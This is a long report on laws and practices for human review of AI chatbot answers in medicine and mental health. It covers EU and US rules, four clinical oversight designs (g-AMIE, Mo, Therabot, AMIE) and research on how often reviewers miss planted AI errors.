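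In tests from autumn 2026, researchers from the Youth AI Safety Institute posed as teenagers and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with ChatGPT for up to an hour. Only a handful of alerts reached the linked parent accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*. The institute concluded that ChatGPT had failed tests tied to three requirements of Adam's Law, including parental alerts. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. Even if the institute's results are right, a missing alert would break the law as enacted only if the company had determined there was an imminent threat and had offered no direct connection to a crisis line.

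Companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more will need an independent audit by 2029, and smaller companies are exempt until 2032. The auditor must examine whether the company has given senior staff responsibility for its child safety controls and the power to carry it out. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who are harmed can also sue.

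SB 1119 deletes the parts of SB 243 that apply to known minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, and the deletion has no later date of its own, so it seems the old protections will lapse six months before the new ones begin.

### The EU's duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns what a person must be able to do. It does not require anyone to read each output. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, obliges the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must either build in the necessary measures or identify measures for the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

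- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of their own possible automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the regulation, Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

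Either a person in the loop or a person on the loop could satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The article does require human approval before anyone acts on a match from certain remote biometric identification systems. Two competent people must separately confirm the match, with some exceptions for police and border work. The article has no comparable rule for health or for children.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, but the wording on it is weak. A provider must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, which a company might try to do with a training slide and an on-screen notice. Making reviewers aware of the bias is easier than helping them resist it, and reviewers who are required to check AI output still miss errors.

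**Which services are high-risk?** A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes education, employment, biometrics and access to essential services. Or it may be part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, if an outside body has to assess that product.

Search assistants are not on the high-risk list, even when they answer questions about medicines. A chatbot does not become high-risk just because children use it, though a tutoring system that evaluates pupils' learning for a school can be. A mental health tool usually qualifies if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness, since it is then likely to be a medical device that needs outside assessment. A similar program sold for general wellbeing probably won't qualify. Because classification depends heavily on the maker's stated purpose,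 a teenager could receive much the same answer from a high-risk system and from one with no oversight duty. The European Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, so some borderline cases may change.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems on the market before those dates qualify for a grace period until their makers significantly change the design.

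### Disclosure, and how review can replace it

Disclosure rules require the least human involvement. According to the law firm HeplerBroom, Utah's 2025 law requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the AI Act requires the same of providers whose systems interact directly with people, unless it is obvious that the system is an AI. Such a notice may help users decide how far to trust an answer, but it does not correct any errors in it.

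Some disclosure rules give organisations a reason to add human review. Article 50(4) requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if the text has been through "a process of human review or editorial control" (as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons) and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. For example, a health charity can leave out the label if a nurse checks an AI-written article and the charity accepts responsibility for publishing it.

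California has a similar rule for clinics. A clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical information must add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. It can leave these out if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

These exemptions apply whether the review is careful or careless. If the nurse only skims the article, readers lose the warning and gain only someone to hold responsible, which matters after an error but does little to prevent one. The EU exemption is of little use for search assistants and private chats, because nobody reviews those answers before they appear and it is doubtful whether a reply to one user counts as text published to inform the public.

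### Rules that name a reviewer but set no standard

A law can require a competent person to review something without defining "review". The table compares the rules that give a person a role. It omits SB 243 and Adam's Law because neither requires anyone to read a conversation as it happens.

| Rule | Who reviews | What the person must do | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Licensed professional | Review and approve recommendations and treatment plans | Time spent, records, how many errors are acceptable |
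| PAUSE bill (not law) | Any employee or agent of the company | Read the statement in context, decide, record the reasons | Qualifications, deadline, whether the decision was sound |
| EU Article 14 (not yet applicable) | Trained people with authority | Be able to monitor, override and stop the system | How often they look and how many errors they may miss |
| EU Article 50(4) | Any reviewer, with someone editorially responsible | Review or exercise editorial control | Expertise and depth of the review |
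| California rule on clinic messages | Licensed or certified provider | Read and review the message | Whether the provider checked it against the patient's record |
| Utah's agreement with Legion | Licensed physician | Review 250 requests and agree with more than 98% | Whether a physician who agreed had looked carefully |

Only the Utah agreement contains a number, and none of these rules requires reviewers to catch a certain share of planted errors.

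Professional law fills part of the gap. An Illinois therapist who approves a dangerous plan without reading it can expect discipline from a licensing board or a malpractice suit. That may be why legislators were content with the words "review and approval". This doesn't apply to the moderator in the PAUSE bill, who needs no licence, or to an Article 14 overseer from outside a regulated profession. Their employers decide what a good review is. Even with therapists, a licensing board usually acts after a complaint, and a client may never learn that the therapist did not read the plan.

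### One coaching app in Illinois, California and the EU

Suppose a company sells therapists an app for clients to use between weekly sessions. A client writes that they panicked on the bus again, and the AI replies at once with encouragement and a breathing exercise. The app also sends appointment reminders, estimates the client's mood from their messages, and drafts a plan for the coming week. Some clients are adults and one is fifteen.

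In **Illinois**, the reminders are lawful administrative support. The therapist may use the draft plan after reviewing and approving it. The live chat is the main problem, because the Act counts emotional support and therapeutic strategies as therapeutic communication, which AI may not conduct directly with clients. The chats would be unlawful even if the therapist read them afterwards. The mood estimate falls under the ban on detecting mental states, even if the therapist approves it. The company might argue that the app is self-help, but that would be hard to defend for a product that therapists give to their own clients.

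The same chat is probably lawful for adults in **California**. The governor vetoed SB 903, which would have required a professional's approval. An app that remembers the client and offers encouragement may well be a companion chatbot, in which case the company must publish a suicide protocol and provide crisis referrals.

For the fifteen-year-old, the app must from July 2027 forget earlier conversations by default and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Forgetting earlier conversations would remove much of the value of coaching between sessions. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from trying to treat a child's mental health, unless it is designed for that purpose, regulated by the FDA as a medical device and covered by federal health privacy rules. When the FDA consulted an advisory committee about generative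 AI devices for mental health in November 2025, it had authorised none. A company that wanted to treat minors would therefore have to plan for device regulation as well as for Adam's Law.

In the **EU**, the rules depend first on what the company intends the app to do. If it is meant to treat panic disorder, it is probably a medical device, and Article 14 will apply from August 2028. The company would have to let therapists see what the AI had told their clients and override or stop it, and the clinic would have to give a trained person the authority to do so. Nobody would have to approve each reply. If the app only offers general encouragement, the company mainly has to tell clients that they are talking to an AI. A version that inferred mood from a client's voice would be an emotion recognition system. Annex III lists such systems as high-risk, and clinics must tell clients when they use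 one.

In Illinois, the company could sell a reduced version without live chat or mood estimates, in which the AI drafts exercises and the therapist edits and approves them. It could show every client a crisis number at all times, which doesn't require detecting a crisis. In California and the EU, it could keep the chat and add a crisis detector. No rule described here would require the company to employ someone to read the conversations the detector flags, even though a distressed fifteen-year-old may need a person to follow up within hours.

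## Reviewing every answer before or just after it is sent

Laws that call for "review" seldom define it, so an organisation that wants a person to read every AI answer has to write the procedure itself. Four projects in medicine and mental health have done so. Google's g-AMIE interviews a patient, and a doctor approves the advice before the patient receives it. Doctors at the French health insurer Alan had to check each message from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes after it was sent. Researchers at Dartmouth College monitored the replies of their therapy chatbot, Therabot, and contacted participants when something was wrong. At a Boston clinic, doctors watched live while another version of AMIE talked to patients. Only g-AMIE had a human in the loop, because users in the other three projects could see a reply before anyone had approved it.

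### What the procedure has to settle

A reviewer needs to see the draft answer, the whole conversation behind it and any relevant records about the user. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, asked ten doctors to design a review screen for g-AMIE. All ten wanted the full transcript as well as a summary. In a later test, the AI left a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of one summary and then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor who read only the summary would have had little reason to question that rating.

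Before an answer goes out, the reviewer can do one of four things:

- approve the draft, so that the user receives it unchanged;
- edit it and then send it;
- reject it and ask for a new draft, more information or an appointment;
- take over, which stops the AI and puts the reviewer in direct contact with the user.

After an answer has been sent, the reviewer edits it by posting a correction that the user can see, and rejects it by hiding it. Hiding an answer does little if the user has already read it, so the reviewer should also explain what was wrong with it.

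Reviewers with too few options may send an answer when they would rather telephone the person. The doctors who tested g-AMIE could only send the message or request a follow-up consultation. In interviews, they asked for more options, including direct callbacks, laboratory tests and emergency referrals. Vedadi and colleagues accept that the doctors might have decided differently with those options.

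The procedure also needs a time limit and a rule for drafts that exceed it. Late drafts should go to a second reviewer, because if the software releases them automatically, users receive answers that no reviewer has approved. Messages that suggest an emergency should never enter the queue, because even a short wait is too long.

The service should tell waiting users that an AI wrote or will write the draft, that a person will read it, roughly when the answer will come, and whom to call if things get worse. "A doctor will reply by four o'clock" is more useful than "your message is under review". The service should not suggest that someone is watching when nobody is, because a user in danger might then wait for help instead of seeking it.

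The record should contain the original draft, the final version, the reviewer's name, the times the reviewer opened the draft and made a decision, and the reason for any change. With both versions, an outside expert can check whether the edits improved the answer. The two times show whether a reviewer approved a long answer faster than anyone could read it. The record should also include the AI model version. Halfway through the Boston study, the researchers switched to a faster model to reduce delays, so a single figure for the whole study combines results from two slightly different systems.

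### Approving advice before the patient receives it

g-AMIE is a version of AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations, and the "g" stands for guardrails. It asks about symptoms and medical history but withholds individual advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. A second program checks each reply for such advice and can revise it up to three times before the patient sees it. When a patient asked whether the problem might be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities at that point.

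When g-AMIE has enough information, it ends the chat and drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with the likely diagnosis and next steps. The doctor sees the transcript, note and message side by side, and can edit the note and message before deciding whether to send the message. Because the interview is already over, the doctor can do this at any convenient time.

The researchers tested the arrangement with actors who played patients in 60 scripted cases. Each actor went through the same case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. Experienced doctors then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had produced them, and a separate group of doctors graded the results.

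The reviewers sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases and asked for a follow-up consultation in the other four. Reviewing a case took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Across all three groups of interviewers, the reviewers thought about 40% of the sections they read needed clinically significant changes.

The graders were less sure that the changes helped. Edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnosis in four cases, reduced it in 13 and made no difference in the other 43. Edits to the human interviewers' work improved the diagnosis more often, in 10 to 12 of the 60 cases. Weak drafts have more room to improve, which may explain part of this difference. But the difference also suggests that a doctor who reviews a good draft should spend less time rewriting the diagnosis and more time looking for specific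 dangers. Both g-AMIE and the human interviewers sometimes failed to recommend urgent care when a patient needed it, and reviewers often added such recommendations. Reviewers also consistently corrected invented details.

These results come from a simulation in which nobody was ill. The doctors had no training in this kind of review, and some made edits for billing purposes or for other clinicians, which the graders may not have valued. The 40% saving comes from comparing two studies and covers only the doctor's working time. A real patient would also have to wait for a doctor to open the case.

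### Checking each message within minutes

Alan had run a medical chat service staffed by doctors since 2020 and added Mo to it in the summer of 2024. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes three weeks of Mo's use with real patients that autumn. Mo's underlying models are now old, so the quality of its answers is mainly of historical interest, but the review procedure could work with any model.

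When a patient opened a chat, Mo restated the problem and asked whether the patient wanted to start with the AI or wait for a doctor. Of the patients who answered, 81% chose Mo. Its messages were a different colour from the doctors'. The assigned doctor had to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes by choosing one of four icons, the last of which hid the message from the patient. A doctor who hid a message had to take over the conversation, and Mo could not rejoin it. Doctors could also stop Mo at any time, even while it was composing a reply. They had the patient's contact details in case of an emergency.

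At the end, the doctor read the whole exchange and graded its questions, advice and accuracy. The doctor then had to write to the patient to confirm or add to Mo's advice.

Mo sent 1,265 messages during the study. Doctors rated 45 of them (3.6%) as poor and hid three, or about one in 420. They rated 95% of the 298 completed conversations as good or excellent and none as dangerous overall, although one contained inaccuracies that a doctor considered potentially dangerous.

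Under the 15-minute limit, a patient could finish a conversation with Mo before the first rating was due. Conversations averaged about four AI messages, and in the group offered Mo, the median reply time was 0.2 minutes for the service and 1.1 minutes for the patient. At that pace, four exchanges take just over five minutes. Doctors may often have rated answers sooner than required, but the procedure did not guarantee it. The compulsory message at the end was therefore the more dependable safeguard, because it reached patients who had already read a bad answer.

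Alan's system also kept 640 of 1,566 conversations (41%) away from Mo because they concerned insurance or administration, or because the patient showed signs of mental distress. The low number of hidden messages therefore doesn't show how Mo would have handled a suicidal patient. Lizée and colleagues, most of whom worked for Alan, warn that their sample may be too small to reveal rare but serious problems. If 1% of Mo's conversations were dangerous, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that a sample of 298 contained none.

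### Reading a therapy chatbot's replies after sending

Therabot is a chatbot that delivers mental health treatment through conversation. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested it with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them access and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The chatbot prompted those with access every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

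If Therabot detected suicidal thoughts or similar danger, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that clinicians also monitored its replies for safety and appropriateness. They contacted participants 15 times about safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written, such as medical advice. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a conversation could reach a clinician within minutes.

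Heinz and colleagues report that 95% of the participants with access to Therabot used it and sent an average of 260 messages each. That is about 26,000 messages from about 101 people. The table shows that interventions were rare.

| | Safety contacts | Corrections | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| Per participant with access | 1 for every 7 | 1 for every 8 | 1 for every 4 |
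| Per message from a participant | 1 in 1,750 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 940 |

These rates are approximate. Some participants may have needed several interventions, so fewer than a quarter may have needed any. The 260 messages include only those that participants wrote, and the calculation assumes that Therabot answered each one once. The average also seems to cover only the first four weeks, so the true rate per message may be somewhat lower.

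Based on the rate per participant, a clinic with 400 similar patients could expect about 100 interventions over a comparable period and would need enough clinicians to handle them. But based on the rate per message, a reviewer would read more than 900 exchanges, or about 22 hours of patients' use, for each one that required action. The vigilance decrement appears during long uneventful stretches like these.

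The 13 corrections are also a poor measure of how good the replies were. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that in earlier evaluations, more than 90% of Therabot's responses were consistent with best practice in therapy. If only 1% of the replies in the trial had fallen short of that standard, that would still have been about 260 replies. Either Therabot had improved enormously, or staff contacted participants only about the worse mistakes. I expect the second is at least partly true of any team that has to decide whether a mediocre reply justifies a call.

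Depression scores fell by 6.13 points on a 27-point scale among Therabot users and by 2.63 points among people on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Because clinicians were in the background for every Therabot user, the trial cannot show how safe the chatbot would be without them or how much they contributed. The 28 interventions also include only problems that somebody noticed.

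Dartmouth also observed that use rose at difficult times, such as the middle of the night. A team that reads messages only during office hours would not see many of the most worrying ones until the next morning. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, concluded that staff must be able to intervene "possibly right away".

### Watching the conversation as it happens

The doctors in Boston had the shortest delay. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic. Each patient described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before the visit. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients directly which diagnoses were possible and advised them to discuss these with their doctor.

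A physician watched every chat over a video call, with the patient's screen shared and the physician's camera and microphone off. The physician had to interrupt if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Right after the chat, the physician spoke with the patient, answered questions and corrected any errors.

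None of the 100 chats met a criterion for stopping. The physician made a remark to the patient three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had treated a past operation as upcoming. A count of stopped conversations would miss these remarks.

Zero stops in 100 chats is encouraging but doesn't rule out a fairly high risk. If 3% of such conversations needed stopping, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in 20. The patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they wrote. The clinic had excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and anyone whose complaint concerned mental health. Even so, two of the 114 patients who began a chat had a pregnancy or mental health issue that their stated reason for visiting had not revealed. A service that excludes certain subjects therefore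 has to keep checking for them during the conversation.

Another doctor was supposed to read the transcript before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors returned, the doctor had not had the chance to read it. Staff had to e-mail the transcripts outside the clinic's record system, and an appointment could go ahead even if the doctor had not opened the message. Doctors in a busy clinic will miss reviews fairly often if nobody notices when they do.

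Live supervision occupies a doctor for the whole conversation and the discussion afterwards. The patient also needs a computer and has to share a screen, which some patients needed help with. Brodeur and colleagues call live supervision resource-intensive and regard it as a gold standard for safety oversight. It makes sense for the first hundred conversations of a new system, when nobody yet knows how it fails.

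### Comparing the four designs

| | g-AMIE | Mo | Therabot | AMIE in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a person acts | Before the patient gets any advice | Within 15 minutes of each message, and at the end | After the reply | During the chat and straight after it |
| What the person can do | Edit, send, request a follow-up | Rate, hide, stop Mo, take over | Contact the participant, correct a reply | Interrupt, comment, correct |
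| Amount reviewed | 60 simulated cases | 1,265 messages | Replies to about 26,000 messages | 100 conversations |
| Interventions | 4 messages withheld, many edited | 3 messages hidden, 45 rated poor | 15 safety contacts, 13 corrections | No stops, 3 remarks |
| Time | About 40% less than a full text consultation | Up to 15 minutes' delay per message | Clinicians reachable within minutes | The whole chat and a debrief |

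Ranking the systems by these intervention counts would be a mistake, because intervening took more effort in some systems than in others. A doctor reviewing g-AMIE could change a word with no downside for the patient, so edits were common. A doctor who hid one of Mo's messages had to take over the whole conversation, and a clinician who corrected Therabot had to contact someone who might be asleep or at work. The more effort an intervention takes, the worse an answer has to be before a reviewer intervenes. An organisation can reduce this problem by also giving reviewers an easier option, such as posting a short correction in the chat.

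Nor do the counts show how many mistakes the reviewers overlooked. Finding that out takes a test with known errors.

### Why approval suits care plans better than conversation

A care plan is one document that a patient will follow for days or weeks. The doctor can read the whole plan, compare it with the patient's record and approve it once. The patient expects to wait, and an hour's delay rarely matters unless the case is urgent. This is why the Illinois rule that a licensed professional must approve AI-written treatment plans is workable.

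Conversation has none of these features. Suppose a clinician had to approve each of Therabot's replies and this took 4.8 minutes, the median time Alan's doctors took to answer patients themselves. An average user with 260 messages would spend almost 21 hours waiting for replies, whereas users in the trial spent about six hours on average using Therabot. Many people would give up, and some would turn to a general chatbot that no clinician supervises.

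Faster reviewers would not entirely solve the problem. A clinician who approves one message at a time has to reread the earlier ones to notice that a conversation is slowly going wrong, and would not have time to do so with several patients writing at once.

Medicine can often avoid the difficulty by separating the live conversation from the decision. g-AMIE, for example, asks questions immediately but holds back its advice. K Health, an American online clinic that Vedadi and colleagues describe, uses a chatbot for the first interview, after which a clinician reads the transcript and deals with the patient. A physician reviews every prescription before it goes out. The separation works because taking a history is less risky than giving a diagnosis. It still carries some risk, since a chatbot that fails to ask about chest pain can mislead the doctor who reads its summary.

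Therapy is harder to divide this way. When someone writes that they feel worthless, the reply is part of the treatment, and there is no later document for a clinician to approve. A mental health service can hold back a diagnosis, a change of medication or a weekly plan until a clinician approves it, but it has to review the conversation itself after replies are sent or approve some of the content in advance.

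### Approving templates and topics in advance

Approving content in advance lets clinicians do their review when no patient is waiting. They can approve the exact words of an answer, or only the subjects on which the AI may write freely.

Early therapy chatbots used fixed wording, which allows a clinician to review every answer that users will see. The Daily Beast's *Chatbots are taking over the world of therapy*, written before the Therabot trial, explains that most of them were "structured", meaning that programmers had determined every response in advance and if-then rules selected one. The user often picked a mood from a list and received matching advice. Fierce Healthcare notes that some of these programs have proved clinically effective.

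But the clinician cannot review every situation in which the software will use that answer. Suppose a clinic approves a reply about dry mouth, a common side effect of some antidepressants. The reply suits most patients who ask about dry mouth, but it is dangerous if a patient also mentions racing thoughts and three nights without sleep, because it ignores possible mania. So the clinic has to approve the conditions for using the reply as well as its wording. The conditions might be that the patient is an adult, takes the usual dose and reports no other new symptom. Any message that does not clearly meet them goes to a pharmacist or doctor.

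Fixed replies also sound mechanical when a conversation is long or personal. Services can sensibly use them where exact wording matters most, such as for crisis numbers, instructions for a missed dose and the message that a human is taking over, and let the AI write the rest. Therabot's crisis button did this within an otherwise free conversation.

Services can also build up a stock of approved answers as questions arrive. ASHABot, another system that Vedadi and colleagues describe, answers questions on WhatsApp from community health workers in India. If it cannot answer one, the question goes to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply, and their answers improve the system's knowledge base. People who later ask the same question may then avoid the wait that the first person had. This approach suits health workers with practical questions better than patients in distress, whose messages are rarely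 similar enough to share an answer.

When people approve only the topics an AI may cover, the AI chooses the wording. The company Hippocratic AI limits its patient-facing agents to fairly low-risk tasks such as medication reminders and calls after a hospital stay. Alan excluded mental distress from Mo's scope, and g-AMIE may discuss symptoms but not diagnoses. In each case, someone decided in advance which mistakes were tolerable without a person approving the answer.

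The weak point is deciding what counts as individual medical advice. Three medical students who labelled 1,309 turns of AMIE's conversations agreed only 80% of the time on whether a turn contained it. The program that screens g-AMIE's messages for such advice matched the final labels in about 96% of turns. With roughly 13 turns per conversation, it would misclassify about one turn in every two conversations, either letting advice through or blocking something harmless. An exact rule, such as "no doses", is easier to enforce and check than "no individual advice".

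A strict boundary also leaves more work for people. Alan's doctors had to handle the 41% of conversations that Mo left to them, and some of those patients were among the most vulnerable. An organisation that removes difficult topics from its AI therefore needs people available to answer them, because otherwise a distressed user gets only a polite refusal.

Approved content also needs maintenance. Each template and topic should have a named owner, a renewal date and a record of the supporting evidence, and the owner should withdraw it at once when medical guidance changes. Reviewers should also read a sample of the conversations that used each template, since an accurate answer may have gone to the wrong patient. If the company changes the AI model, it should test the topic boundaries again before patients use the new version, because the earlier results came from the old model.

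## How many errors reviewers catch

Tests with planted errors show that reviewers can miss many of them. In the test most like pre-publication review, primary care doctors let about two thirds of the faulty drafts through.

### Watching for something rare

The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines during the Second World War missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had good reason to concentrate. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a clock face for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped twice its usual distance. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

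Many later experiments have confirmed this vigilance decrement. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch for them. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes three possibilities. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure of, or less likely to be paying attention at all. The cause affects how an organisation should respond, since a reluctant reviewer may need an easy way to mark a case as doubtful, while one who has stopped reading needs a break.

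Reviewing text differs from watching a clock because a reviewer has to judge every answer. In several experiments with complex displays, people performed steadily for hours but missed many signals throughout. A reviewer may therefore show no decline during a shift and still miss many errors.

The effect of rarity probably carries over better. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, and Therabot's clinicians found a reason to step in only about once in 940 exchanges.

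### Accepting what the machine suggests

According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to follow incorrect advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, a doctor might approve a wrong dose in a draft, or a moderator might ignore a worrying conversation because no flag appeared.

A wrong approval does not prove bias, since the reviewer may not have known the right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases in which someone first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong suggestion.

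*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These percentages may not apply elsewhere, because the researchers made up the suggestions and few hospitals would use a product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

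People also defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A reviewer can look up a dose in a minute, but has to reread the conversation to judge whether a friendly reply fails to address a hint of suicidal intent.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six suggestions.

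Doctors who received faulty suggestions in half their cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Because the other half of their suggestions were sound, the loss on the faulty cases alone may have been nearly 28 points. The doctors' 20 hours of training did not fully protect them from the faulty suggestions. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

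### Doctors who edit AI drafts

The test that most resembles pre-publication review is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors.

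On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. In a survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

With only four faulty drafts, the result depends heavily on how hard those errors were to see. The doctors may also have read less carefully than they would for a real patient. But more than one draft in five was faulty, which should have made them more alert than they would be in a service where errors are rare. The share of errors that doctors miss in a real clinic could therefore be higher or lower.

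In a 2023 study reported in *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer doctors answered simulated patients' questions themselves and then edited drafts by GPT-4. The doctors judged that 7.1% of the 156 drafts could cause severe harm if sent unedited and that one could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or what the patient should do about it.

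The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the AI drafts 169 and the edited versions 160. The content of the edited replies was also closer to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies. Agreement between doctors rose from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More consistent replies may be good for patients, but the doctors seem to have adopted the AI's assessment of the case as well as its wording, so they could have edited a draft carefully and still left in a wrong judgement about urgency.

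In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) watched nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and the patient's expectations. Telling the AI what to change was easier for the doctors than editing the text themselves, but new errors appeared. A reviewer who sends a draft back for revision therefore has to reread the whole new version.

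Other evidence suggests that clinicians do not passively accept AI output. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a doctor. A statistical classifier could not distinguish those doctors' notes from the notes of doctors who had no chatbot to draw on.

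This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy AI output wholesale. But a reviewer can change the tone of a draft, add a telephone number and still leave the wrong dose in place. Neither result shows what share of errors the clinicians caught.

People do much better when their whole task is to find errors. In an experiment by Gertz and colleagues, which *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises, doctors checked 200 radiology reports with planted errors. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% and less senior doctors 80.0%. Some of the errors were easy to spot, such as spelling mistakes or "left" in place of "right", so these rates are only roughly comparable with Biro and colleagues' 33%. Even so, an organisation should probably separate checking a draft for danger from improving its style.

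### Why a better AI is harder to review

As an AI improves, its errors become rarer, and people miss a larger share of rare errors. A long run of good answers also builds trust, as the ten correct mammogram suggestions were meant to do. Training tends to remove the obvious failures first, so those that remain, such as a missed hint in a long conversation, are hard for reviewers to notice too. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that when a machine takes over routine work, people lose the practice they need to supervise it.

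A better AI also fails visibly less often, so reviewers get fewer reminders that it can fail. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people who supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants often felt highly confident after missing a defect. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, so this is only suggestive evidence that a visible failure helps reviewers catch hidden defects for just a short time.

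A more accurate AI can let fewer errors through even if its reviewer is less alert. Suppose one system makes an error in 1 of 20 answers and its reviewer catches 80% of them. In 10,000 answers, it makes 500 errors, and 100 get through. A better system makes an error in 1 of 200 answers, and its reviewer catches 60%. In 10,000 answers, it makes 50 errors, and 20 get through. Even without a reviewer, only 50 would get through. But the second reviewer reads about 333 answers for each error caught, compared with 25 for the first.

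### When adding a person makes results worse

A reviewer can also change a correct answer to a wrong one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

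Overall, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

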